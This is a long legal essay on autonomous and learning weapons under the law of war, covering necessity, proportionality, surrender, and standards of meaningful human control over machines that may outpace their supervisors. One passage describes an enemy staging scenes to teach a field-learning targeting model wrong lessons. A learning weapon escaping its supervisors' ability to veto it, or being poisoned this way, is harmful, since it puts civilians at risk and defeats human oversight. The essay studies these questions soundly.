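# Human control of AI weapons and the balance between military necessity and humanity as learning systems surpass people

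## Military necessity, humanity and human control: the basic ideas

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It permits the force that an army needs to weaken its enemy and forbids suffering and destruction beyond that. Much of it requires judgement, such as deciding whether a man on a roof is a fighter or whether destroying a bridge justifies the deaths of people who live beside it. Software now does part of this work. Some programs find and rank targets for an officer to approve, and some weapons, once launched, choose and strike targets on their own.

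Whether armies can use such machines lawfully and humanely depends partly on how well the machines pick targets compared with a competent person. It also depends on whether the supervisor can notice a bad choice and stop it in time. Here, "supervisor" means the person who approves, watches or can stop a machine's targeting decision.

Evidence of a system's accuracy cannot settle whether people control it, because a more accurate system may be harder to correct. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, 10 of them unlawful, and the supervisor catches nine of the ten. One unlawful attack goes ahead. Now suppose a more accurate system proposes only two unlawful targets in 100, but works so fast that the supervisor catches neither. Two unlawful attacks go ahead. These figures are invented, and they leave out lawful attacks that a supervisor wrongly blocks, which can also lead to deaths.

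### Necessity and humanity

The first formal agreement to ban a weapon in war was a response to a new bullet. lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, gives the history. In 1863 Russian military authorities invented a projectile that exploded on hard surfaces, for blowing up ammunition wagons. An 1867 version exploded on contact with soft material, including the human body. The explosion has a military use against a wagon, but against a soldier it adds little except injury, because an ordinary bullet already puts him out of the fight.

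The St Petersburg *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (1868) follows much the same reasoning. Its premise is that the only legitimate object of war is "to weaken the military forces of the enemy". Disabling soldiers is enough for that, and arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go beyond it. The parties therefore gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles under 400 grammes in wars among themselves. They also reserved the right to meet again when science improved the armament of troops.

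In modern law, the principle of military necessity permits force needed for a legitimate military purpose, unless the law otherwise forbids it. The principle of humanity forbids suffering, injury and destruction not needed for such a purpose.

The condition in the first definition, that the law must not otherwise forbid the force, was long disputed. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, already required measures to be both indispensable and lawful, as quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. A German doctrine, *Kriegsräson*, held instead that the necessities of war override its rules. After the Second World War, German generals argued before an American tribunal that necessity excused reprisal killings of civilians under occupation. The tribunal rejected the argument, and Schmitt (2010), in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International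 Humanitarian Law*, treats the post-war trials as having settled the question. Necessity therefore limits force as well as permitting it, and a commander cannot use it to justify breaking an absolute prohibition.

Some rules do make an exception for military necessity. The regulations attached to the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. They ban weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering" without any such exception. Under the convention's preamble, the laws of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience still apply in cases the drafters had not foreseen, and those cases are not left to "the arbitrary judgment of military commanders."

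That clause matters for weapons that no treaty names, though lawyers disagree about how far the two principles can restrict military conduct on their own. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, sets out the disagreement in *The Principles of Humanity and Necessity* (2023). Some lawyers hold that the principles only guide the reading of specific rules. The ICRC takes the broader view that they can make an operation unlawful even where no specific rule forbids it.

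### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Today's rules on choosing targets are mainly in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but did not ratify it, and Israel and India never signed. Lawyers widely regard its core rules as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

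Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A soldier asleep in barracks is a lawful target, but the baker who delivers bread there is not unless he takes up a rifle, and then only while he fights. If in doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian. Buildings and vehicles become military objectives through their nature, location, purpose or use, and only if destroying them offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school can therefore become a lawful target and later stop being one without looking any different.

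Proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law, explains that the test applies only when the target is military, because a direct attack on even one civilian is already unlawful. A lone sniper on the roof of a full block of flats is a lawful target, but a bomb that brought down the building would almost certainly fail the test.

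The principle of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible steps to do so, such as verifying targets. If the workers at an ammunition depot go home at six and the attack loses nothing by waiting, the attacker should wait until they have left.

Distinction settles the balance between necessity and humanity in advance, because no military advantage, however large, justifies deliberately attacking a civilian who is taking no part in the fighting. Whoever applies the rule mostly has to establish the facts, though these include what people are doing and intend to do. Proportionality requires someone to weigh necessity against humanity afresh for each attack, and lawyers dispute whether a machine can do that.

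### The steps of an attack

An attack is a series of tasks, and software can take over some of them while people keep others. Suppose a lorry stops beside a block of flats every night, and an army suspects the lorry is carrying rockets.

| Step | The task | With software that recommends targets | With a weapon that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice the lorry | Software searches video and other intelligence | The weapon's sensors search an area after launch |
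| Identify | Establish that it carries rockets and not furniture | Software proposes a label; a person should check it | Software decides |
| Weigh | Compare the expected harm to residents with the advantage of destroying the rockets | Software may estimate the harm; a person judges | A person judges beforehand for a whole area and type of target, or software judges on the spot |
| Approve | Decide to attack this lorry | A person decides | A person approved the mission at launch; nobody need approve this lorry |
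| Strike | Deliver the weapon | A person, or a guided munition | Software |
| Assess | Find out what the attack hit and whom it hurt | Analysts, often with software | Analysts or software, if anything can still observe the place |

In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua uses a similar scheme, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Hua notes that machines have long done much of the observing and, once a person has picked the target, much of the acting. Learning software could also replace people in the middle of the loop, where they interpret intelligence and choose among courses of action. In the table, those are the steps from identifying to approving, where the law is most demanding.

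Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target. But a commander who launches a weapon into an area before anyone knows which lorry it will hit can verify in advance only that the area and the type of target are suitable. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy West Point, asks whether the operator must then verify the particular target or the system itself.

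### Weapons, recommendations and loops

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is close to the US Defense Department's wording, which also covers weapons that an operator can override. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that landmines, missile interceptors and radar-homing missiles all qualify, and armies have had them for decades.

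A target recommendation system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve. It may be far more advanced than a landmine, but it is not an autonomous weapon because it does not attack anything itself.

The wording of a definition determines which machines it covers. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results without a human operator intervening. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad, since an interceptor built only to hit missiles can kill people when debris falls on a town. The definition may also be too narrow, because it joins the three verbs with "and", whereas a bill in the US Congress uses "or". A weapon that selects and attacks targets but leaves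 identification to someone else could therefore fall outside the agreed text.

A common shorthand describes the person's role in using a weapon. In Hua's version, a weapon with a person *in* the loop selects targets and uses force only on human command. With a person *on* the loop, the weapon acts by itself while someone who can override it watches. With people *out of* the loop, it acts with no human input. The shorthand leaves out how much time the person has and what they know. An officer with 20 seconds and a number on a screen is in the loop, as is one with an hour, the original video and a lawyer in the room.

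The officer with 20 seconds is more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A supervisor who spots a mistake needs to be able to veto the machine's attack and to substitute a different one, because the duties in Additional Protocol I call for both. An attacker must cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive, which requires only a veto. But when several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least, and a supervisor who sees only the machine's first choice may never learn that there was another.

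Many states and campaigners call for meaningful human control, a disputed standard that requires people to understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon's use of force, beyond formally approving it. Governments also speak of "appropriate" human judgement or "sufficient" involvement. There is also disagreement about whether learning weapons need their own standard.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) note that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target, time or place of its attack, because the weapon's surroundings trigger it. They recommend combining three kinds of measure. The first limits the weapon, for example by letting it attack only rocket launchers, within a marked area, for two hours. The second limits the setting, by keeping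 the weapon away from places where civilians live. The third lets a person watch the weapon and intervene.

Only the third depends on a supervisor keeping pace with the machine. Limits on area and duration constrain a fast weapon as much as a slow one, but they don't determine which of two lorries inside the area should be spared. Diplomats in Geneva have not settled how far such advance measures suffice. One question before them is whether people can exercise judgement and control before the system selects a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* (2025) from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the UN talks.

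### How learning systems behave

Older military software follows rules that programmers wrote, such as firing if an object approaches faster than a set speed. A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training, either on data or by trial and error, rather than from rules written by hand. A learning weapon is an autonomous weapon that selects targets with a learning system, whether or not the system keeps training during use.

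To train a network to recognise rocket launchers in aerial photographs, for example, engineers collect many pictures and label each one. The network turns each picture into a score between 0 and 1 through a long series of calculations that depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. At first the scores are useless. If a picture of a launcher scores 0.3, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After enough repetitions the scores fit the labels well, even though nobody has given the network a definition of a launcher.

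Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a reward. The system tries actions, receives a number that measures success, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Hua's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using human games, and soon far surpassed human players.

Hua separates two consequences for control: such a system is unpredictable (hard to anticipate) and inscrutable (hard to explain afterwards). Unpredictability comes from the gap between the training examples and the world. If most of the launchers in the photographs stood on snow, the network may have learned to give high scores to snow, and nobody will notice until the weapon is used somewhere without it. Testing can find many such errors, but no test covers every combination of light, camouflage and damage. The system is inscrutable because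 each score depends on an enormous number of weights, and no single weight stands for "rocket tube". The commander who launches a weapon needs predictability, while the supervisor who has to approve a proposed target and the investigator of a bad strike need an explanation.

How serious this problem is depends on when the learning stops. Engineers can freeze a model by fixing its weights before anyone uses it. The weapon in the field is then the one they tested, and its errors, though perhaps unknown, do not change. A frozen model can still change its behaviour during a mission if it keeps a memory of what it has seen, because that memory becomes part of its input, but testers can at least include this effect in their trials.

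A model that continues learning in the field changes its weights, so after a week of fighting its earlier test results no longer describe it. An enemy who understands this process could also stage scenes to teach the model the wrong lesson. If the assessment after an attack wrongly records dead civilians as fighters, the system learns to treat the attack as correct. Lundgren and Wood conclude that systems able to alter themselves in this way "almost certainly cannot" undergo the testing required to field a weapon lawfully.

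Hua's argument mainly concerns systems of this second kind, and Hua describes reinforcement learning as training on the job. But reinforcement learning can also take place in a simulator, where engineers train a system by trial and error and then freeze it before deployment. Such a weapon may use surprising tactics even though it does not change in use.

### Five ways to surpass people

To call a machine better than its supervisor can mean at least five things, and each affects control differently.

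Speed is the most obvious limit on human control. A missile interceptor may have only seconds to act, and a person who needs longer than that to understand the situation cannot decide in time whether to veto the action, however good their judgement.

A sensor may register heat or radio signals that people cannot see. Hua adds that deep learning, which uses many-layered networks, can draw distinctions its human trainers could not have programmed. A supervisor then cannot check the machine by looking at the same picture. But a system that is good at detecting objects may still misread a situation. It might detect a man under trees at night but miss that he is trying to surrender, which would make it unlawful to attack him.

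A large volume of data raises a similar problem, even without any special sensor. If a system bases a recommendation on a month of intercepted calls and drone video, a supervisor could in principle follow every step that led to it, but checking them all might take another month.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed people in tactical skill, the ability to pick actions that win, and Hua sees great potential in such skill for the problem-solving that war requires. But Go has exact rules and a fully visible board, and the program could play as many practice games as it needed. None of these is available in war. If a machine does gain such skill, a less skilled human supervisor may be unable to tell a brilliant move from a blunder. Vetoing every move that looks strange would lose the benefit of the machine's skill, while approving them all would remove the human check on its decisions.

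Machines and people are hardest to compare on value judgements. A game of Go has a clear winner, but there is no agreed way to score whether 12 expected civilian deaths are excessive against the destruction of one lorry of rockets. If the measure is agreement with experienced commanders, a machine can match people but never surpass them. Ranking a machine above people requires a different measure, such as consistency between similar cases or fewer civilian deaths for the same military gain. Hua favours something like the second and suggests that future weapons could be programmed to minimise civilian harm. That would still not settle how much harm a given military advantage can justify.

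A supervisor can be worse than the machine in the first four respects and still be the better judge in the fifth. But good judgement depends on accurate facts. An officer who thinks 12 deaths are too many for one lorry can apply that view correctly only if the estimate of 12 is right, and the machine may have produced that estimate.

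## Legal analysis: can a machine weigh military advantage against civilian harm?

Several provisions of Additional Protocol I balance necessity against humanity. Article 51(5)(b) contains the proportionality test. Article 57(2)(a) makes the same test one of the precautions an attacker must take, along with verifying the target and choosing weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm. Article 57(3) requires an attacker choosing among targets that offer a similar advantage to prefer the one least dangerous to civilians.

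The ICRC holds that incidental civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker both took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. A strike can therefore pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful because a smaller bomb would have achieved the same objective.

### Estimates and value judgements

These duties combine estimates of fact, which later evidence can show to be wrong, with judgements of value, which it cannot.

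| What the attacker must settle | Estimate of fact | Judgement of value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian harm | How many people are in the building, and what the blast will do to them | How to count a lost leg or a ruined water supply against a death |
| Military advantage | What the strike will destroy, and how soon the enemy can replace it | How much that matters to the operation |
| Whether the harm is excessive | None, once the two estimates above are in | Whether the advantage justifies the harm |
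| Feasible precautions | Which other weapons, times and angles are available | How much delay, cost or risk to its own troops the army should accept |
| Similar advantage under Article 57(3) | What each target would yield | How large a difference still counts as similar |

American targeting doctrine also separates factual questions from the judgment of whether civilian harm is excessive. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) describes five questions that staff must answer. Software can help with the first four: whether they have positively identified the target, whether civilians or protected objects are within the weapon's effects, whether another weapon or method would spare them, and, if not, how many civilians the attack will probably injure or kill. The fifth is whether the harm is excessive and whether the decision should go to a higher commander.

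Lawyers do not agree on what "excessive" means. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that incidental losses should never be extensive. According to the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber warfare, extensive damage can be lawful if the advantage is great enough, and even slight damage can be unlawful if the advantage is negligible. A programmer following the commentary would cap the harm at a fixed level, while one following the manual would let the cap rise with the value of the target.

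In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. It found that weighing military advantage against civilian harm often means comparing "unlike quantities and values". Since commanders differ in doctrine and combat experience, the committee suggested judging them by what a reasonable military commander would have done. That standard may be good enough for a court reviewing one past decision, but it doesn't give an engineer a number to program into a weapon.

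### Three attacks under one limit

In a hypothetical case, five lorries are due to carry rockets to the front tonight. A commander has told a targeting system to reject any attack expected to kill more than five civilians, and the system finds three possible targets.

| Attack | Target | Share of the rockets stopped | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The loading yard in the town | 100 percent | 4 |
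| B | A bridge at the edge of the town | 100 percent | 1 |
| C | A fuel dump in open country | 80 percent | 0 |

The limit permits all three. Article 57(3) favours B over A, because B gains the same advantage with less danger to civilians. A machine can work this out without deciding what a life is worth, and it would probably find such improvements among thousands of possible targets more reliably than a tired staff officer. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, accepts that choices under Article 57(3) inherently require judgement, but argues that machines could help attackers comply, partly because an uncrewed aircraft can wait over an area and gather more information before anyone chooses.

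Choosing between B and C requires an exchange rate. Let *r* be the number of percentage points of advantage that the attacker would give up to avoid one expected civilian death. The attacks then score as follows:

- A: 100 − 4*r*
- B: 100 − *r*
- C: 80

B scores higher than C if *r* is below 20 and lower if *r* is above 20. A never comes first as long as civilian deaths count at all. The Protocol does not set a value for *r*. If 80 percent of the advantage counted as "similar" to all of it, Article 57(3) would require C, but the Protocol does not define that term.

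The system also cannot work out the rate from the commander's limit. Suppose five deaths is the point at which stopping all the rockets is no longer worth it. That implies a rate of 100 ÷ 5, or 20 points per death, which makes B and C equal. The limit also marks only where harm becomes unacceptable. A commander who would tolerate five deaths if there were no alternative may still give up considerable military advantage to avoid one.

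The choice also depends on the facts. If the system has missed someone who sleeps under the bridge, so that B would kill two people instead of one, C becomes the better choice at any rate above 10.

One proposal is to measure both sides in lives. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, discusses Elliot Winter's version, which compares the deaths and injuries an attack would cause with those it would prevent. If the rockets on the fifth lorry would kill three soldiers, B takes one life and saves three. The calculation is easy once someone has decided that a soldier's life and a civilian's count the same, but that is a value judgement. Heller, who generally defends autonomous weapons, rejects the proposal because the two sides are often too different to compare. For example, an attack might destroy one tank and its crew of four but also wreck infrastructure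 that civilians depend on.

### The case for human judgement

In a 2012 passage that Heller quotes, Peter Asaro makes one of the deeper objections to machine judgement. He argues that lives and military objectives have no fixed values, and that people partly set those values through the moral decisions they make in judging proportionality. If he is right, there is no correct *r* for an engineer to find before the commander decides. By picking C, a commander decides that one death outweighs a lorry-load of rockets that night.

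Markus Wagner, also quoted by Heller, raised an objection about distinction: he doubted that programmers could easily quantify whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. His objection is somewhat weaker now, because learning systems don't depend on rules written by hand.

Asaro's argument has weakened less. Engineers could train a system on thousands of past decisions by commanders, and it would behave as though it had an exchange rate between military advantage and civilian harm. But that rate would blend the views of people who disagreed with one another, and nobody would have chosen it or be able to defend it.

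Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, gives a harder case of distinction, in which a frightened mother runs after her two children as they play with toy guns near a soldier. Heller thinks software might tell a toy from a rifle more reliably than the soldier could, and might understand the mother if she shouts in a language the soldier doesn't speak. But Heller concedes that a person would be better at seeing that the children are playing if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing clear.

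Saxon makes a different argument, which would apply even if machines judged well. In Saxon's view, humanity and military necessity both express respect for human dignity, since both limit force to what a legitimate purpose requires. When the two principles conflict, someone has to reason about values, an ability Saxon regards as central to human identity. Saxon argues that handing this task to a machine gives away something human, and that "nothing could damage human dignity more". Saxon sees dignity as the reason the law of war exists, and so concludes that armies should not field fully autonomous weapons.

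Saxon argues that people must weigh military advantage against civilian harm themselves, but would let machines gather data, estimate damage and even identify people as friend or enemy. Saxon sees no need for human reasoning in fast, instinctive action such as close combat, and grants that a machine may sometimes distinguish fighters from civilians better than a soldier. Saxon considers the objection that machines lack compassion legally irrelevant, and recommends a "co-active" weapon design in which person and machine share the work.

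No improvement in software can overcome this argument, but it rests on a premise that the treaty does not state. Article 57 places duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, without specifying how much of the reasoning they must do themselves. Saxon also considers a practical objection. Swarms of autonomous weapons might win wars quickly and with fewer deaths, in which case limiting them to protect dignity would mean that more people die. Saxon answers that machines can take over much of the fighting while people keep the difficult decisions. That is reasonable when there is time to decide, but Saxon expects faster weapons to remove that time, and a co-active design doesn't restore it.

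### Values set beforehand

The most common reply to Asaro is that a commander can set the values before the attack and the machine can estimate the facts during it. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher proposed something like this in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). Armies already have methods for estimating collateral damage, and software can run them. A commander could give the weapon a cautious limit on civilian harm for each type of target and adjust it as circumstances change. Schmitt did not claim that the machine could set the values itself, and in a 2013 passage that Heller quotes, he thought it unlikely that machines would soon be able to make robust assessments of a strike's military advantage.

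The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed similar software, called an "ethical governor". It sits between the part of a robot that proposes to fire and the weapon. The governor checks each proposal against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may shoot only if the shot breaks none of them and its orders oblige it to engage. The governor also compares the damage expected from different weapons and firing positions with the limit set by the target's military importance, and blocks the attack if every option would exceed that limit.

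People have to supply that measure of importance. In the example, a governor of this kind could enforce the limit of five, and could select B over A if its designers programmed it to minimise harm. To choose between B and C, it would need someone to enter *r*. Arkin's design thus applies a value judgement that people have made, which is what its defenders want.

Heller adds that critics compare machines with an idealised commander. Many military lawyers doubt that soldiers can truly apply the proportionality test either. Civilians can also walk into the target area after a commander launches a cruise missile, which may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. These points lower the standard a machine has to reach, but they do not show that any machine reaches it. Commanders also misjudge proportionality in different ways, whereas software with a bad exchange rate between military advantage and civilian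 harm would repeat the same error in every weapon that ran it.

In some attacks the weighing hardly matters. Heller's examples include missile defence and an attack on a submarine, where few if any civilians are nearby, and a strike on an enemy leader so important that only massive civilian harm would be excessive. Heller also expects accurate weapons to make hard cases rarer. A drone that fires three grams of explosive at one person's head kills nobody else, so if that person is a lawful target, the attack is bound to be proportionate. But accuracy does not help if the drone picks the wrong person, and an army with very small weapons may be more willing to strike in crowded places where such mistakes are more likely.

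### When the battle changes

The proposal to set values beforehand works only if the values are still right when the weapon strikes. William Boothby, a lawyer whose work Saxon discusses, thinks a planner can sometimes ensure this. The planner specifies the area to search, the target, the munitions, and how certain the recognition must be. In a largely empty or purely military area, the planner may be able to foresee that every attack the weapon could make would be lawful.

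Saxon replies that such planning only brings the weapon to the entrance of the battlefield. Nobody can foresee every change in a battle, so the software has to handle whatever the planner did not foresee.

A machine can deal with some changes more easily than others. In the bridge example, suppose the weapon takes off at ten in the evening to stop rockets meant for an offensive at dawn. At midnight a bus breaks down on the bridge with 30 people aboard. A camera can detect this, and the estimate for B rises from one death to perhaps 20, which exceeds the limit of five and stops the attack. At one o'clock the enemy cancels the offensive and starts to negotiate a ceasefire. Nothing looks different at the bridge, but the rockets now matter much less, so even one death may be excessive.

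Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled once it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. British and American military manuals assess that advantage from the attack as a whole, not its separate parts, so the value of a bridge can depend on a decision made 100 kilometres away, which a weapon's camera cannot detect. Someone has to relay that decision to the weapon, and enemy jamming may prevent it. Jensen sees no legal need for a person to make the judgement, but still holds that an autonomous weapon must be able to call off an attack on evidence from outside as well as on what it detects itself.

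Preset values therefore remain fairly reliable when the facts at the target change, provided the sensors can detect the change, but they become unreliable when the target's importance changes. A cautious limit offers some protection, but it also blocks attacks that a commander on the spot would rightly approve. Letting the values expire also offers protection. A judgement made at launch is at most about 15 minutes old when a cruise missile lands, but the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours.

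When American cruise missiles struck the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence in Baghdad during the Clinton administration, the president was aghast to learn that they carried no cameras and that nobody could turn them back. An autonomous weapon with a good radio link would improve on those missiles because its commander could call it off. One that flew for hours without a link would be worse, because it could still attack after its commander had abandoned the judgement behind the strike.

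Boothby's empty areas avoid most of the difficulty. If no civilians can be present, the expected harm is zero, so the exchange rate between military advantage and civilian harm doesn't matter, even as the battle changes. This is the strongest legal case for autonomous attack, and it covers a good deal of war at sea and in deserts but very little of the fighting in towns. In towns, a more capable machine might itself revise the target's value as intelligence comes in. Tests are needed to show whether language models can do this well, but a machine that did it would be making the judgement that Schmitt and Arkin leave to people.

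### Does necessity protect enemy fighters?

Proportionality weighs military advantage against harm to civilians and gives no weight to the lives of enemy fighters. On the traditional view, an army may attack combatants at any time because of their status, even when they pose no immediate threat, unless they have surrendered or are out of action.

The ICRC challenged this in its 2009 *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. According to the guidance, force against a lawful human target must not exceed what is actually necessary to achieve a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. One of its examples is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an attacking air force by telephone. He is taking a direct part in hostilities and has lost his protection. But if the restaurant is in territory that the side under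 attack firmly controls, its soldiers may be able to arrest him at no extra risk to themselves or to bystanders, in which case they should not kill him.

Ryan Goodman defended a similar duty in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013), relying partly on the drafting history of the 1977 Protocol. He argued that the law forbids killing an enemy when capture would serve just as well and killing is therefore manifestly unnecessary. Schmitt replied the same year that the law contains no general duty to wound or capture first. He argued that the rule protecting people who are out of action already covers many of the same cases, because a fighter wholly at his enemy's mercy may already be in that enemy's power, which would make it unlawful to kill him.

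In the clearest cases the two views lead to nearly the same result. They differ over a fighter who is still free and armed but could be taken alive by a patient opponent. This difference seldom matters much for human soldiers, because capture is dangerous and neither view requires a soldier to risk his life to spare an enemy, but robots could make such cases common.

### A weapon with no life to protect

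A soldier who cannot tell whether a man is holding a rifle or a broom may have to shoot before he finds out. A robot can wait or move closer, because no one dies if it is destroyed. Arkin sees this as a reason to expect robots to behave better than soldiers. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, accepts every advantage that Arkin claims and concludes that such robots should not be lethal.

Wood argues that an army wins by putting enemy soldiers out of action, and that a wounded or disarmed soldier is out of action as surely as a dead one. The St Petersburg Declaration used the same reasoning in 1868. Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Suppose a robot shoots accurately enough to hit a man in the leg, and can accept the risk of him shooting back while it takes aim. Designing it to aim at his chest instead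 would then cause more deaths without making victory more likely.

Wood treats the robot as a weapon, not a soldier, which avoids much of the dispute between Goodman and Schmitt. Even if soldiers may kill any enemy combatant they meet, the rules on weapon design still apply to the robot. Wood also cites a 1997 ICRC project that proposed that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if more than 25 percent of its victims die in the field or more than 5 percent die in hospital. States never adopted those figures as law, but a machine with superhuman aim, programmed to hit the parts of the body where wounds are usually fatal, could well exceed them.

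Lethal robots might fight better than robots that shoot to wound. Wood concedes that if they do, necessity gives no reason to forbid them, but argues that the state must first show both that lethality brings a real military advantage and that the robot needs to make the lethal decision itself instead of asking a person. Wood bases this on Article 36, which requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful before adopting it. This reads a lot into the article, which does not list what the legal review must prove.

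Many armed drones carry missiles such as the Hellfire, which cannot be aimed to wound rather than kill. Wood answers that the drone should request a person's permission before using lethal force. To save time, that person could give blanket permission in advance. But this would undermine most of the argument, because an officer who grants blanket permission at launch, like the user of an autonomous weapon, approves a mission in which the machine will decide whom to kill.

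The argument also depends on who else is nearby. The robot may have no life to protect, but the soldiers behind it and the civilians whom an enemy rocket crew is about to hit could be killed. Wood admits that a bullet in the leg can kill, and a man with a shattered knee can still press a button. Wood makes a good case that killing a lone sentry who faces a ground robot would be unnecessary, but the case is weak when a crew is seconds away from launching rockets. Between these extremes, whether an attack has to be lethal depends on a judgement about the situation, which Wood doubts robots can yet make.

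### Surrender and wounds

Whatever necessity requires against an active fighter, Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The ban covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as being in this condition. Boothby and Saxon conclude that an army may not use an autonomous weapon against people if the weapon cannot recognise surrender, even in an empty desert.

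Autonomous weapons could probably recognise the usual gestures of surrender. Heller cites work from 2023 reporting that existing ones can already recognise raised hands. Some critics worry that fighters will fake surrender in order to attack, but Heller points out that this trick works on people too. Often the best warning of a false surrender is that the enemy reaches for the rifle he has just put down. A machine could detect that movement as quickly as a soldier and, with no fear for itself, wait longer before firing.

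Surrender is harder to recognise in less standard situations. In the trenches of the First World War, soldiers could mistake a peaceful shout in a foreign language from a dark dugout for a threat. A man who wants to surrender to a drone has to know that it is there and guess which signals it will recognise. Artillery cannot accept a surrender either, but its crew usually cannot see anyone trying to surrender, whereas the sensors on a drone hovering 20 metres from a man can detect him. Since Article 41 covers people whom the attacker should have recognised as surrendering, better sensors on a weapon may increase what the law demands of the attacker.

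Wounds are harder to recognise than surrender because they come with no signal. A motionless body on a thermal image may be an unconscious soldier, whom the law protects, or one who is asleep or lying in ambush, whom an army may attack. A medic would walk over and look. An expendable ground robot could do the same, but a drone that carries only explosives can do little except wait or strike.

It is unclear whether the proportionality rule protects wounded fighters. Suppose one fighter keeps firing a machine gun from a trench where six of his comrades lie badly hurt. An attacker may not aim at the six, but a bomb that destroys the gun will kill them too. Lawyers dispute whether the attacker must weigh those deaths. The text of Article 51(5)(b) covers only harm to civilians, so a weapon programmed to follow the wording would give the six deaths no weight.

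## Legal analysis: must people control a weapon that decides better than they do?

Lawyers disagree about whether the law would still require an officer to watch a weapon that could tell fighters from civilians, estimate blast damage and find the least harmful target more reliably than the officer could.

No article of Additional Protocol I explicitly requires a person to control a weapon. The closest is Article 57(1), which requires that "constant care shall be taken" to spare civilians in military operations but does not specify who must take it. Hua treats this as the core duty from which the more specific precautions follow, but its content is vague. The ICRC's commentary calls it a general principle. The Tallinn Manual adds that everyone involved in a cyber operation must stay continuously sensitive to its effects.

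David Akerson, whose argument Hua reports, thinks that an army breaches its duty of constant care to civilians when it replaces people with a machine, because it can no longer exercise that care once a robot makes the choices. Hua replies that the duty exists to spare civilians, so a weapon that spares more of them complies better, even with nobody watching.

They differ over whether constant care is a duty to pay attention or a duty to achieve a result. Much of the law on targeting concerns conduct, so a commander who expected two deaths, on good evidence, has not broken the proportionality rule if 20 people die. This supports Akerson to some extent, as does the word "constant", which fits badly with care that ends at launch. But an army can also take care by choosing the better machine. A hospital may look after a patient better with a ventilator than with a nurse squeezing a bag by hand,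 though it usually keeps a nurse on the ward too.

### Four standards

The strictest standard requires a person to approve each attack. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the UN talks, Roff and Moyes (2016) derive this standard from Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that the drafters meant people, and intended them to use their judgement in each attack. On this reading, a weapon may move from one attack to the next only if a person orders it to. Approval has to come from a commander who knows the particular place and time, so an order from the general who planned the campaign is not enough. Pressing a button because a computer recommends it doesn't count as approval either.

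Much depends on what counts as "an attack". Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not fix its limits. One attack can include several uses of force against several objects, and nobody has settled how far apart these may be or how long the attack may last. An army could therefore treat a two-hour hunt for rocket lorries across a province as a single attack and approve it only once. Roff and Moyes recognize this danger and want the requirement of human control to keep the concept of an attack from expanding. But their standard depends on the same concept it is meant to protect, so states would probably need to write limits on area and time into any treaty. Their demand for timely intervention is also looser than it sounds, because they allow another machine to intervene.

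Some of this vagueness was deliberate. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate. Hua regards it as an academic idea that can guide weapon design but is not a rule of existing law.

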